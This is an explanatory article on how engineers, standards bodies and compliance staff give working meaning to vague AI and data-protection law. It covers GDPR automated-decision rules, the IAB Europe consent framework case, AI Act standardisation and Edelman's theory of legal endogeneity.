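# How technical communities' readings of ambiguous AI law shape what the law becomes

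## How a vague rule gets a working meaning before a court rules

Legislators often write duties about artificial intelligence and automated decisions in general terms, without specifying what an organisation must do to meet them. Engineers, computer scientists, compliance staff and standards committees usually decide this first, because they have to build or document a system long before a judge hears a case about it. Their interpretation becomes a technical reading of the law when they put it into practice as a method, metric, document or design.

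The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains a well-known example of a vague rule. The regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, gives people who face certain fully automated decisions, such as an automatic refusal of credit, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It doesn't specify whether a company should hand over source code, a formula, a list of the data it used or a plain prose explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the first detailed answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the person may ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. By then banks, insurers and credit agencies had been subject to the duty for nearly seven years.

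Researchers had proposed a reading of the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" before the law applied. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, proposed that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could learn which features counted most, or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Their reading is sensible, but the phrase could have supported several others.

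### Why legislators leave the words open

Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 US congressional staff members involved in drafting statutes and asked why statutes end up ambiguous. The need for consensus was named by 99%, the complexity of the issue by 93%, lack of time by 92%, and the wish to leave decisions to agencies by 91%. These reasons reinforce one another. A word like "adequate" lets two camps vote for the same bill while expecting different things from it, and it spares the drafters a technical argument they have no time for. On technology, one staff member advised against prescribing specifics: "You leave it up to the agency."

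At the time of the survey, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The survey gives some reason to doubt that Congress will now write more precisely. Staff members mostly denied that *Chevron* was why they left terms open, and 32 of them told Gluck and Bressman that it made them *more* specific, since they wanted to keep agencies under close control. Gluck (2025) adds that the Supreme Court has never set a predictable order among its rules of interpretation and that the end of *Chevron* will not change this, so drafters still cannot foresee how a judge will read an open word.

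Since 1985, under a policy called the "New Approach", EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, follows the same pattern. Its drafters wrote in *Recital 121* that standardisation should play "a key role" in giving providers technical solutions in line with the state of the art. A practical argument for this approach is that a minimum accuracy figure fixed in 2024 would have become outdated quickly, and a committee can revise a standard without sending the law back to Parliament.

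Delegation also lets legislators avoid resolving conflicts between their own aims. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives an example from the AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act has no rule for when the most accurate design is one that nobody can effectively oversee, so whoever writes the specification has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

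Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined "high-impact" systems, harm and companies' duties in general terms and left the substance to later regulations. This became a political problem, as industry, labour organisations, academics and civil society all objected that they could not assess rules that did not yet exist. The bill lapsed in 2025.

### Which texts bind whom

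Six kinds of text matter here, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (in the EU, a regulation or directive) | The legislature | Everyone it covers, including the regulators and courts that apply it |
| Recital | The same legislature, in the preamble to an EU law | Nobody by itself; judges use it to interpret the articles |
| Agency guidance | A regulator or other public authority | Neither the courts nor the public |
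| Technical standard | A standards organisation, usually private | Nobody, unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory |
| Code of practice (under the AI Act) | Outside experts and interested parties, in a process the Commission runs | Nobody; companies choose whether to sign |
| Court judgment | Judges | The parties and, depending on the court, other courts |

The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state, unlike directives, which each country implements through its own laws. The same text of each law therefore governs companies in all 27 countries, and one influential reading of it can spread across all of them.

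Texts without binding force matter more than the table suggests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its *Index of Recitals*, says recitals can clarify a legal rule but are not rules themselves. On guidance, the European Commission says that only the text of the GDPR has legal force and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. It gave the same warning about its AI Act guidelines in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, notes that national authorities should take those guidelines into account but remain free to read the law differently, and that the Court's own interpretation is years away. Yet when the Court interpreted "meaningful information" in 2025, it relied on a recital and a page of non-binding guidelines, so a company that had followed both would have predicted the ruling better than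 one that had ignored them.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that one of three recognised organisations writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so public authorities have to prove non-compliance. Codes of practice carry no such presumption, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but companies can use them to help show that they meet their duties.

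Only a court can settle the meaning, and some rulings apply more widely than others. When a national court asks the Court of Justice of the European Union what an EU law means, the Court answers the question and the national court decides the dispute. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In the United States, a federal appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so a company can face two readings of the same statute until the Supreme Court rules.

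### Six steps from a deadline to a judgment

A technical reading of a vague rule typically becomes established in six steps. Online advertisers' handling of consent under the GDPR went through all six, and the record is unusually complete.

1. An organisation has to act by a date. From May 2018, websites and advertising companies that relied on users' consent needed a way to collect it and to prove that they had it. No court had yet ruled on what the GDPR's idea of consent meant for a pop-up on a web page.

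2. Its staff choose a reading. In this case the choice fell largely to IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising. In its reading, consent became a set of preferences that a user expresses on a screen and that software can record and pass on.

3. The reading becomes a tool, a template or a metric. IAB Europe built the Transparency and Consent Framework to standardise the process for online publishers, as DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) recounts. At its centre is a string of letters and numbers, the TC String, which encodes a user's choices and travels with them to the companies that take part.

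4. Others copy it. According to industry estimates in Crowe's *Belgian Ruling Shakes European Advertising Standard TCF*, hundreds of thousands of websites use the framework, including those of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and X. A small publisher has little reason to pay a lawyer for a fresh view of consent when its competitors all use the same off-the-shelf one.

5. Regulators and auditors meet it as normal practice. The Belgian data protection authority published its decision against IAB Europe in February 2022, almost four years after the GDPR applied. It imposed sanctions and demanded a plan for compliance, and in January 2023 it approved the plan that IAB Europe submitted, according to the timeline in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*. The argument had become one about repairing the framework. Nobody was asking any longer what consent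 might look like if someone designed it afresh.

6. A court accepts or rejects it. The Market Court in Brussels, which hears appeals against the regulator, referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2022, received answers in March 2024 and ruled on 14 May 2025. It annulled the regulator's decision, put its own in its place and kept most of the findings, including a fine of €250,000, as Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* reports. It also found that the framework's use of the TC String did not fully comply with the GDPR.

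The reading lost after seven years, but by then it had determined what a large share of European internet users saw when they opened a web page. Crowe described the framework's version 2.0 as still widely in use after the ruling. The fine was small beside the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A judgment at step six can correct a practice, but it comes too late to undo most of its effects.

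*When organizations rule* (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges grew more willing over time to treat employers' own personnel policies and procedures as signs of compliance, particularly where the plaintiff had little clout. The finding applies to AI law only by analogy, because it concerns personnel practices rather than software.

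The early steps are already under way for AI. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards on high-risk systems, and Just Security argues that companies are meanwhile writing the standards that regulators will later apply to them. In its view, a company's internal documentation becomes the rule's working meaning, and it predicts that the first court cases will probably refer back to that documentation. The pressure has eased since, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

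Some readings never leave the organisation that made them, which can be worse than a reading that spreads. The Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately affecting parents from immigrant backgrounds. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so outsiders had only the agency's own practice to judge it by.

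### Who does the reading

Academic computer scientists produce definitions, metrics and methods, and because they do not have to comply with the rules themselves, they are free to work out where a rule breaks down. Goodman and Flaxman did this with the GDPR's provisions on discrimination. On a narrow reading, the provisions cover only variables that record sensitive facts directly, such as ethnic origin, and achieve little because a postcode can stand in for race. On a broad reading, they cover every variable that correlates with a sensitive one, and removing all of those may leave a model that predicts almost nothing. Goodman and Flaxman also see an opportunity for computer scientists, whom they encourage to take the lead in designing algorithms and evaluation frameworks.

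Compliance engineers work to deadlines inside companies and produce plainer material, such as consent banners, logs, template letters and model documentation. Much of it never becomes public. It probably determines how a vague rule applies in practice more often than anything else in this list, because it is what customers receive.

Standards committees write clauses that others can follow and check. The most important one for the AI Act is Joint Technical Committee 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Its officials attend as non-voting observers and review the finished text against the law, but the Commission describes the drafting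 as private, market-driven and consensus-based.

Safety teams at AI companies produce risk thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and internal policies on when to release a model. They focus on how systems fail and how to measure that before deployment, while lawyers focus on responsibility and what a person can contest. Just Security attributes much of the vagueness in AI rules to this difference. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had detailed provisions on testing for dangerous capabilities but did not explain how the results would affect liability.

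Auditors come last, and they cannot certify that information is "meaningful". They tend to turn a loose reading into a checklist they can verify, such as five items a letter must contain, and their clients then build to meet the checklist.

### When a reading has shaped the law

All of these people produce far more readings than ever shape the law. A technical reading has shaped the law only if a court, regulator or legislator took it up, or if it governed conduct for years without a court or regulator ruling against it. A proposal in a journal meets neither condition, however many computer scientists cite it. IAB Europe's reading of consent met the second condition until the Belgian decision of February 2022.

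The first condition needs care because similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing. A judge who describes an explanation much as a computer scientist did may have taken the idea from an agency's guidelines, the parties' lawyers or common sense. A citation is good evidence that the judge borrowed it. The second condition is harder still to apply, since companies and regulators may leave a practice alone either because they think it right or because the people it harms do not know about it and could not afford to sue if they did.

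## Four views of technical communities as interpreters of law

Everyone in this debate accepts that engineers and compliance staff interpret vague laws before courts do, but they disagree about how much of that early interpretation lasts and whether the public loses by it. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman and her followers argue that regulated organisations end up writing the law that governs them. Some computer scientists and legal scholars think a legal idea changes as soon as someone turns it into a formula, even if nobody stands to gain from the change. Defenders of delegation answer that experts close to the technology work out what a vague law requires better than legislators could. Many lawyers regard every technical reading as provisional, since a court or a legislature can overrule it.

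### The regulated write their own law

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) asked why so much inequality by race and sex persisted in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She attributed it to legal endogeneity ("endogenous" means produced from within), in which the organisations that a law is supposed to restrain help create its meaning, and courts then adopt that meaning.

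The process begins with an ambiguous statute. US employment law forbids discrimination without requiring any particular policy, office or procedure, so an employer cannot tell from the text what will satisfy a judge. Personnel managers and lawyers advise employers on what to do, and they tend to present the law as a risk for the firm to manage. Edelman calls this professional framing. Firms respond by creating "symbolic structures" that signal attention to the law, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance procedure or a diversity officer. These spread because employers copy one another and lawyers reassure clients that such measures protect against liability. Some reduce discrimination, but they are taken as signs of compliance whether or not they do.

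Managers then absorb the legal ideas into ordinary management, a stage Edelman calls the managerialization of law. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how managers recast racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication, and how "diversity" came to cover styles of dress as well as race. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers present the structures to the court as evidence of good faith. Employees' lawyers may also accept the structures and advise against suing if the employee never used the firm's complaint procedure. In the last stage, judges defer to the structures, inferring from the mere existence of a policy that the employer did not discriminate. Their opinions become precedents and give other employers another reason to adopt the same policies.

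This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Krieger and colleagues point out that most federal judges have led organisations and, as lawyers, represented large ones. A firm with a handbook and an appeals panel probably looks well run to them.

The main test of the theory is *When organizations rule*, a 2011 study of court opinions by Edelman, Linda Krieger and three other researchers. A 2015 paper by Krieger and colleagues, which reused the data, describes how the original team assembled it. The team searched Westlaw for every federal decision under five civil rights statutes and found 34,578 district court opinions and 16,604 appeals court opinions. They put each group in date order and took every fiftieth opinion, replacing any that did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then read all 1,024 sampled opinions and recorded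 how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to layoff plans.

For each structure, the coders noted whether the judge mentioned it, whether the judge thought it relevant to discrimination, and whether the judge deferred to it. They counted deference only where the judge treated the structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked. If the judge examined this even briefly, they did not count the case as deference, so the figures probably understate how much judges relied on employers' policies.

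Some judges never asked whether an employer's structure was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court faulted a dismissed employee for not using the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. Others called a structure adequate while reciting facts that suggested it was not. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had changed its rating system for layoffs and ranked the plaintiff much too low on a relevant criterion, but the court dismissed both facts as irrelevant. A few judges admitted that a structure was defective but relied on it anyway. The harassment policy in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) required an employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the person she accused. The judge acknowledged this but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

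District judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found no deference in the appeals courts before 1980, but the rate rose to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Legal doctrine does not explain the pattern well. In 1998 the Supreme Court made complaint procedures expressly relevant to hostile work environment cases, yet judges deferred even more often in cases about an employer's intent, where no such ruling applied.

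Krieger and colleagues found that employees won at least something in 43% of the opinions. After controlling for the type of plaintiff, court and claim, they found that each additional structure to which a judge deferred cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. An employee with an even chance of winning would drop to roughly one in four. A structure that the judge had examined and approved lowered the odds only slightly more, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

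Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out from written opinions that judges made up their minds first and cited the policies afterwards, but they give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. Deference made the biggest difference among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also mattered just as much in a subset of 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case about intent without a trial. At that stage judges may not draw inferences against the employee, so a judge looking for a respectable justification would be unlikely to choose deference.

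These checks address conscious pretext but do less to account for the strength of the underlying cases, which nobody measured. A judge who faces a weak claim may see no need to examine the grievance procedure, and the employee would have lost anyway. Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of cause doesn't matter much for the theory, because when a run of precedents favors employers with untested policies, other employers will learn that such policies are enough. That is a fair point about what employers learn, but it leaves open how often deference changed the result.

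Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found in 2006 that hiring and promotion goals raised the number of women and minority managers when someone held the organisation to them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. So Edelman's complaint applies only to judges who accept a policy without first establishing that it works.

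In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and attended product demonstrations and industry webinars. He found that some central requirements, including consent and "privacy by design" (the principle that designers should consider privacy from the start), are too unclear to constrain anyone much. The clear rules mostly require a process, and software can generate the paperwork. Staff then work through trainings, audits and checklists to protect the company from lawsuits and investigations. Waldman says the last stage, deference, has begun but is incomplete, with some statutes and regulators' orders already accepting the mere presence of such structures as evidence of compliance. His evidence is much stronger on how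 compliance staff think than on how often judges defer to them.

Waldman's 2022 article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* describes how politically opposed US states and a divided Congress have converged on one model for new privacy laws. The model gives individuals a set of rights and requires companies to run internal compliance programmes. Waldman finds the convergence surprising because scholars generally think the model is risky in the United States. It fits Edelman's theory if legislators wrote existing company practices into law, but it would look much the same if they had copied the GDPR or California's privacy law, which is the usual explanation.

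Just Security's June 2026 argument about AI providers resembles Edelman's, except that her employers had an established practice for judges to accept, whereas AI providers are filling a gap left by official bodies. They fill it because they are closest to the system and have the strongest incentive to find something workable. The article proposes testing any AI rule by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider's compliance against something other than the provider's own choices. A rule that a hiring system must be "accurate" fails if the provider picked the only benchmark on file, but would pass if it included a published test method written by someone else. Just Security's example of a good specification is a set of 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which told employers how to compare pass rates between groups and what sort of study would justify a selection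 test.

Edelman's theory applies more in some settings than in others. *Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, takes three conditions for endogeneity from her work: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the law and the firm. Much AI regulation meets all three. The second condition also makes the theory hard to prove. Researchers can compare the number of women a firm promotes with its written policy, but they have no such measure of how "meaningful" a piece of information is. Until a court defines a duty to provide meaningful information, it is hard to show that a company's version falls short.

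### Translation changes the meaning even without self-interest

Selbst, boyd, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied researchers who were trying to make machine learning fair, a group with much less to gain than Edelman's employers. They argued that these researchers, though well-intentioned, kept producing definitions of fairness that failed outside the laboratory.

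They blame abstraction, the habit of describing a problem only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Software depends on abstraction. For example, a programmer can use a sorting routine without caring who will read the sorted list. But the details a programmer ignores often decide whether an outcome is fair. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this habit.

The framing trap is modeling too little of the system. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date may treat two racial groups alike in its scores, but a judge decides who goes to jail and may follow the score for some defendants more than for others. The portability trap is carrying a definition of fairness from one setting to another, such as from hiring to lending, as if it meant the same thing in both. The ripple-effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around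 it. Judges, for example, may start to see their job as checking a score. Solutionism is failing to ask whether the problem needed a technical answer.

The formalism trap, the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture a concept that people settle partly by procedure and argument, matters most for legal interpretation. Under American law on unintentional discrimination in hiring, for example, an employee first shows that a practice screens out one group more than another. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employee can still win by showing that the employer refused an available, less harmful alternative. A ratio of selection rates covers only the first step. An engineer who tunes a hiring model until the ratio looks acceptable has satisfied the part of the law that fits into a formula, and may sincerely believe that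 the law requires nothing more.

Waldman's research on technology companies offers some evidence that this happens with privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* summarises an earlier study in which he interviewed engineers and observed how they designed products. Privacy officers tended to think of privacy as a matter of trust, while many engineers thought of it as choice architecture, meaning the menus and settings a user faces. The engineers made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first. Waldman traces this partly to their education and the colleagues they work with. A company whose privacy officer wants to do more than the law requires can therefore still ship a product that does less. IAB Europe's reading of consent narrowed a legal idea in a similar way, although commercial interest also pushed in that direction.

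Anyone who applies an open-ended word to a real case narrows it, so the translation loss that Selbst and colleagues describe is not peculiar to engineers. A judge narrows a word by ruling that a particular letter was not "meaningful", and a regulator does so by writing a handbook. Formal definitions at least make the choice visible. Goodman and Flaxman could show the dilemma in the GDPR's rules on discrimination because they asked exactly which variables a company would have to remove, a question that lawyers could have left vague for years. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and expect automated compliance to follow the letter of the law more closely than people do, because it removes human error.

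The reply is stronger where the law has a clear letter to follow than where the legislature chose an open word so that people could go on arguing about it. A judge who narrows such a word decides one dispute and gives reasons that the next litigant can attack. An engineer who narrows it to a metric inside a product settles every later case the same way, and the people affected usually do not know that anyone made a choice. Selbst and colleagues would let engineers keep formal methods, but ask them to draw the boundary of the system wide enough to include the people who use it and to attend to process as well as results. In legal terms, the specification for a credit model should cover how a refused applicant can challenge the decision as well as how often the model errs.

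### Delegation to experts works better than detailed statutes

Defenders of delegation compare it with having the legislature write the details itself, which European governments tried for years. Before 1985 the European Community often put technical specifications for products into its directives. Ministers had to agree unanimously, and talks over a single type of product could last until the specification was out of date. Under the New Approach, ministers needed to agree only on essential requirements. A manufacturer could follow the European standard or show that it had met the requirements in some other way, so a better design did not have to wait for an amendment to the law.

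American scholars developed a broader version of the argument, which they called "new governance". Orly Lobel, in *The Renew Deal* (2004), contrasted it with the regulation of the New Deal era, in which agencies issued commands and punished breaches. In the newer model the state sets goals, firms and other affected groups help work out how to reach them, and everyone revises the rules as they learn what works. In a 2008 article, Cristie Ford applied the idea to securities law, with regulators setting broad principles and firms working out much of the detail. A firm knows its own processes better than an agency does, and people who help design a rule may take it more seriously. On this view, the vagueness that Edelman treats as the source of the problem is useful because it leaves room for experiment.

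The best evidence for this optimism comes from interviews with chief privacy officers. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed officers whom their peers regarded as leaders in the field, and published the results in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and a later book. According to Waldman's summary, these officers treated legal rules as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of other people's data, and some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers and employees.

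Bamberger and Mulligan compared this with research from 1994, which had found that American firms neglected privacy, partly because the law was so ambiguous. The law on the books was still ambiguous when they did their interviews, but in their account the pressure on firms had grown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun to use its vague power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, and state laws forced companies to announce data breaches. Privacy officers could not predict the FTC's next move, so they aimed to do more than the minimum. This challenges Edelman, who treats ambiguity as an opening for empty compliance, and suggests that the effect of ambiguity depends on whether an active regulator enforces the law.

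Public officials can also interpret ambiguous law. California's online privacy statute requires a "conspicuous" privacy policy, and the state's attorney general turned that word into specific recommendations on readability and design. The recommendations came from an expert office that answers to voters, and companies and customers could check a policy against them.

Marino and Lane, two computer scientists at Cambridge, would leave much of the compliance work to software. They argue that human teams cannot keep up with AI systems that contain dozens of models and change so continually that an assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They also cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. In their blueprint, an "Inspector" takes in information about the system, such as its training data, human oversight and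 accuracy, and works out which legal provision it breaches and where. A "Mechanic" then repairs the fault, for instance by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and runs the Inspector again, repeating this until the Inspector finds no breach. Ideally, they say, the repaired system goes straight back into use, since waiting for a person to test it would lose some of the speed.

Marino and Lane acknowledge that much of the information comes from outside suppliers, and that checking it without direct access to their data is still an open research problem. Their demand that the Inspector be accurate raises a deeper difficulty, because measuring its errors requires test cases with known right answers. One of their own examples is the AI Act's rule that training data must be reasonably free from errors. If no court has said how many errors are reasonable, the person who labels the test cases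 decides, and the software then applies that decision everywhere. Automation would speed up compliance with an interpretation of the law, but people would still have to supply the interpretation.

Critics of new governance made a similar complaint long before AI. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that they may serve largely as window-dressing that gives a firm legitimacy and reduces its liability. Bamberger and Mulligan's method does not fully answer this complaint, because they chose leaders of the profession and asked them about their own work. Their interviews are good evidence of what delegation can achieve in favourable conditions, but weak evidence of what an average company does. A privacy officer's outlook also may not reach the engineers.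 In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman notes that the GDPR explicitly relies on in-house professionals to keep interpreting it, and questions whether that can work.

Standards committees, the usual alternative to in-house staff, are often short of money for the task, according to Just Security, and their industry members have a reason to keep specifications loose. Overall, the evidence supports delegation where somebody outside the firm can check the result. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found much the same about diversity programmes, and the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied worked under FTC oversight.

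### Courts and legislatures keep the last word

Many lawyers would say that these arguments confuse what companies do with what the law means. A company may design its systems around its own reading of "adequate", but a judge need not defer to that reading. Since *Loper Bright*, American judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means. If a federal agency can no longer claim deference, a trade association or a software vendor has an even weaker claim to it.

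Judges do sometimes examine employers' practices critically. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman lost a promotion because her husband worked for the same company, which cited its rule against nepotism. She won after the judge looked at the rule and how the company had used it. The company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there and had never mentioned it to her until she complained, and her promotion would not have broken it anyway. In Krieger and colleagues' data, employees were far more likely to win when a judge had examined a structure and found it inadequate.

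Legislatures can also intervene, so even the highest court's reading can be temporary. In 1991 Congress overrode several Supreme Court decisions that had made employment discrimination harder to prove. Just Security raises concerns about providers but accepts that what they write may not survive review by a court or regulator. A company that builds on its own reading risks having that reading rejected, as IAB Europe's experience with consent shows.

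But a court has final authority only over the disputes that reach it. Most discrimination complaints in the United States never produce a judicial opinion, usually because the parties resolve them earlier. People rejected by an AI system are even less likely to sue, since they often don't know which standard the company applied or who wrote it.

Judges also might not use their authority to decide independently. The employee in *Leopold v. Baccarat* pointed out that her employer's harassment procedure violated the interpretive guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency in charge. The judge set the guidelines aside because they were not binding, but in the same opinion deferred to the employer's procedure, which had no legal authority at all.

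Formal rules on deference may matter less than lawyers assume. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) compared how federal agencies fared in court under different historical approaches to deference and raised the possibility that the doctrine has no material effect on whether they win. The study covers agencies, not private standards, so it applies only indirectly to AI companies, but it is a reason not to assume that judges began reading statutes afresh in 2024 when the Supreme Court told them to.

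*Loper Bright* itself leaves experts another opening. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Court said that judges should leave an agency's conclusion alone where Congress had entrusted the question to the agency. The 2024 majority, as *Deference Realities* recounts, read such cases as confined to "factbound determinations". In much of AI law, questions of fact are hard to separate from questions of law. Whether the word "adequate" requires attention to false alarms is a question of law, but whether a false-alarm rate of 3% is adequate for a fraud detector looks at least partly like a question of fact. A judge may welcome an expert's answer to the second kind of question.

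### Where the views part

Four disputes come out of these arguments, and each of them turns on evidence that somebody can collect.

1. **Whether courts adopt technical readings.** Edelman's followers expect judges to accept a practice more readily as it becomes more common, often without examining it. Lawyers who stress the last word expect judges to start from the text and purpose of the statute. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are a useful test, because computer scientists published detailed proposals years before the Court of Justice ruled. What the Court cited, and where it departed from the proposals, can help separate influence from coincidence.

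2. **Whether meaning survives translation into a metric.** Selbst and colleagues expect a formula to drop whatever people could have contested, while Marino and Lane think software can follow the law closely if it has good enough information. American hiring law has almost fifty years of experience with one simple ratio, enough to see whether employers and courts remembered what the ratio left out.

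3. **Whether guidance without legal force still governs conduct.** On a strict view of legal authority, guidance is advice that a court may ignore, as the judge in *Leopold* did. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews suggest that companies watch a regulator closely even when its demands are vague. The revealing cases are those in which an agency withdraws its guidance and companies have to decide whether to carry on as before.

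4. **Who does the writing.** The case for delegation assumes that the experts are competent, reasonably independent and open to challenge. Edelman and Just Security expect regulated companies to dominate, because they have the money, the information and the most at stake. Membership lists and successive drafts can show who took part and whose wording survived. If Selbst and colleagues are right, though, a perfectly balanced committee would still lose something when it turned a legal word into a specification.

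## Do courts adopt technical readings? The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its first major ruling on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in December 2023, after researchers had argued about those rules in print for seven years. It gave a second in February 2025.

### What the regulation provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, express their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't list an explanation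 among these safeguards.

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people about its use of their data, whether it got the data from them or from someone else. Article 15 lets a person ask the company later what it is doing with their data. For automated decisions, all three use the same phrase, requiring the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing.

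The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. Under Recital 71, the safeguards around an automated decision should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a text that put a right to an explanation in the article itself, but the final negotiations left it in the recital. The binding articles use a vaguer phrase.

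### Four readings of the same words

Goodman and Flaxman brought the issue to machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2016, saying that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They knew that a recital is not law, and relied mainly on the phrase "meaningful information". They asked, as engineers would, what anyone can explain about a trained model. They borrowed a list of three obstacles from the sociologist Jenna Burrell: companies conceal how they decide, most people can't read code, and the way a model weighs thousands of variables doesn't match the way people reason. They thought the GDPR's duties to inform people, and to do so intelligibly, partly addressed the first two obstacles, and they treated the third as a research problem.

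In one simulation, Goodman and Flaxman gave every imaginary loan applicant a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race, and drew samples of 500 people. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the model's 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. White applicants always got loans. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the population, they got none, because the model had too few examples of them and its estimates were too uncertain. The explanation that Goodman and Flaxman proposed as a minimum, an account of how inputs relate to predictions, would have shown that race mattered here, but not that the cause was a small sample combined with a cautious lender.

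Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that only Recital 71 promises an explanation of a particular decision, and that it has no legal force. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. A person can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed. On their reading, a bank could send the same paragraph about its scoring system to everyone it refused. They thought this limited right was a weakness in the law and recommended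 adding a right to explanation.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles answered both papers. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". In their view, judges should read the right functionally, according to the purpose of the information, which at a minimum should let people exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They also attacked the distinction between the system and the decision on technical grounds. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows the input and has a good enough account of the system can work out why it decided as it did.

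Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much. Their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called Article 22 and its recital a "strange mishmash of texts" that could not firmly be said to require an explanation in any circumstances, and warned that member states might interpret the provisions differently. Their more basic objection, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), was that lawyers take the "logic" of a decision to mean reasons that a person could follow and dispute, while machine-learning explanations describe statistical patterns. These explanations tend to work best when a model has a few inputs that mean something to a lay person. They also put the burden on the person who was refused, who usually has neither the time nor the expertise to use them. Edwards and Veale preferred duties on the people who build systems, such as impact assessments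 and certification.

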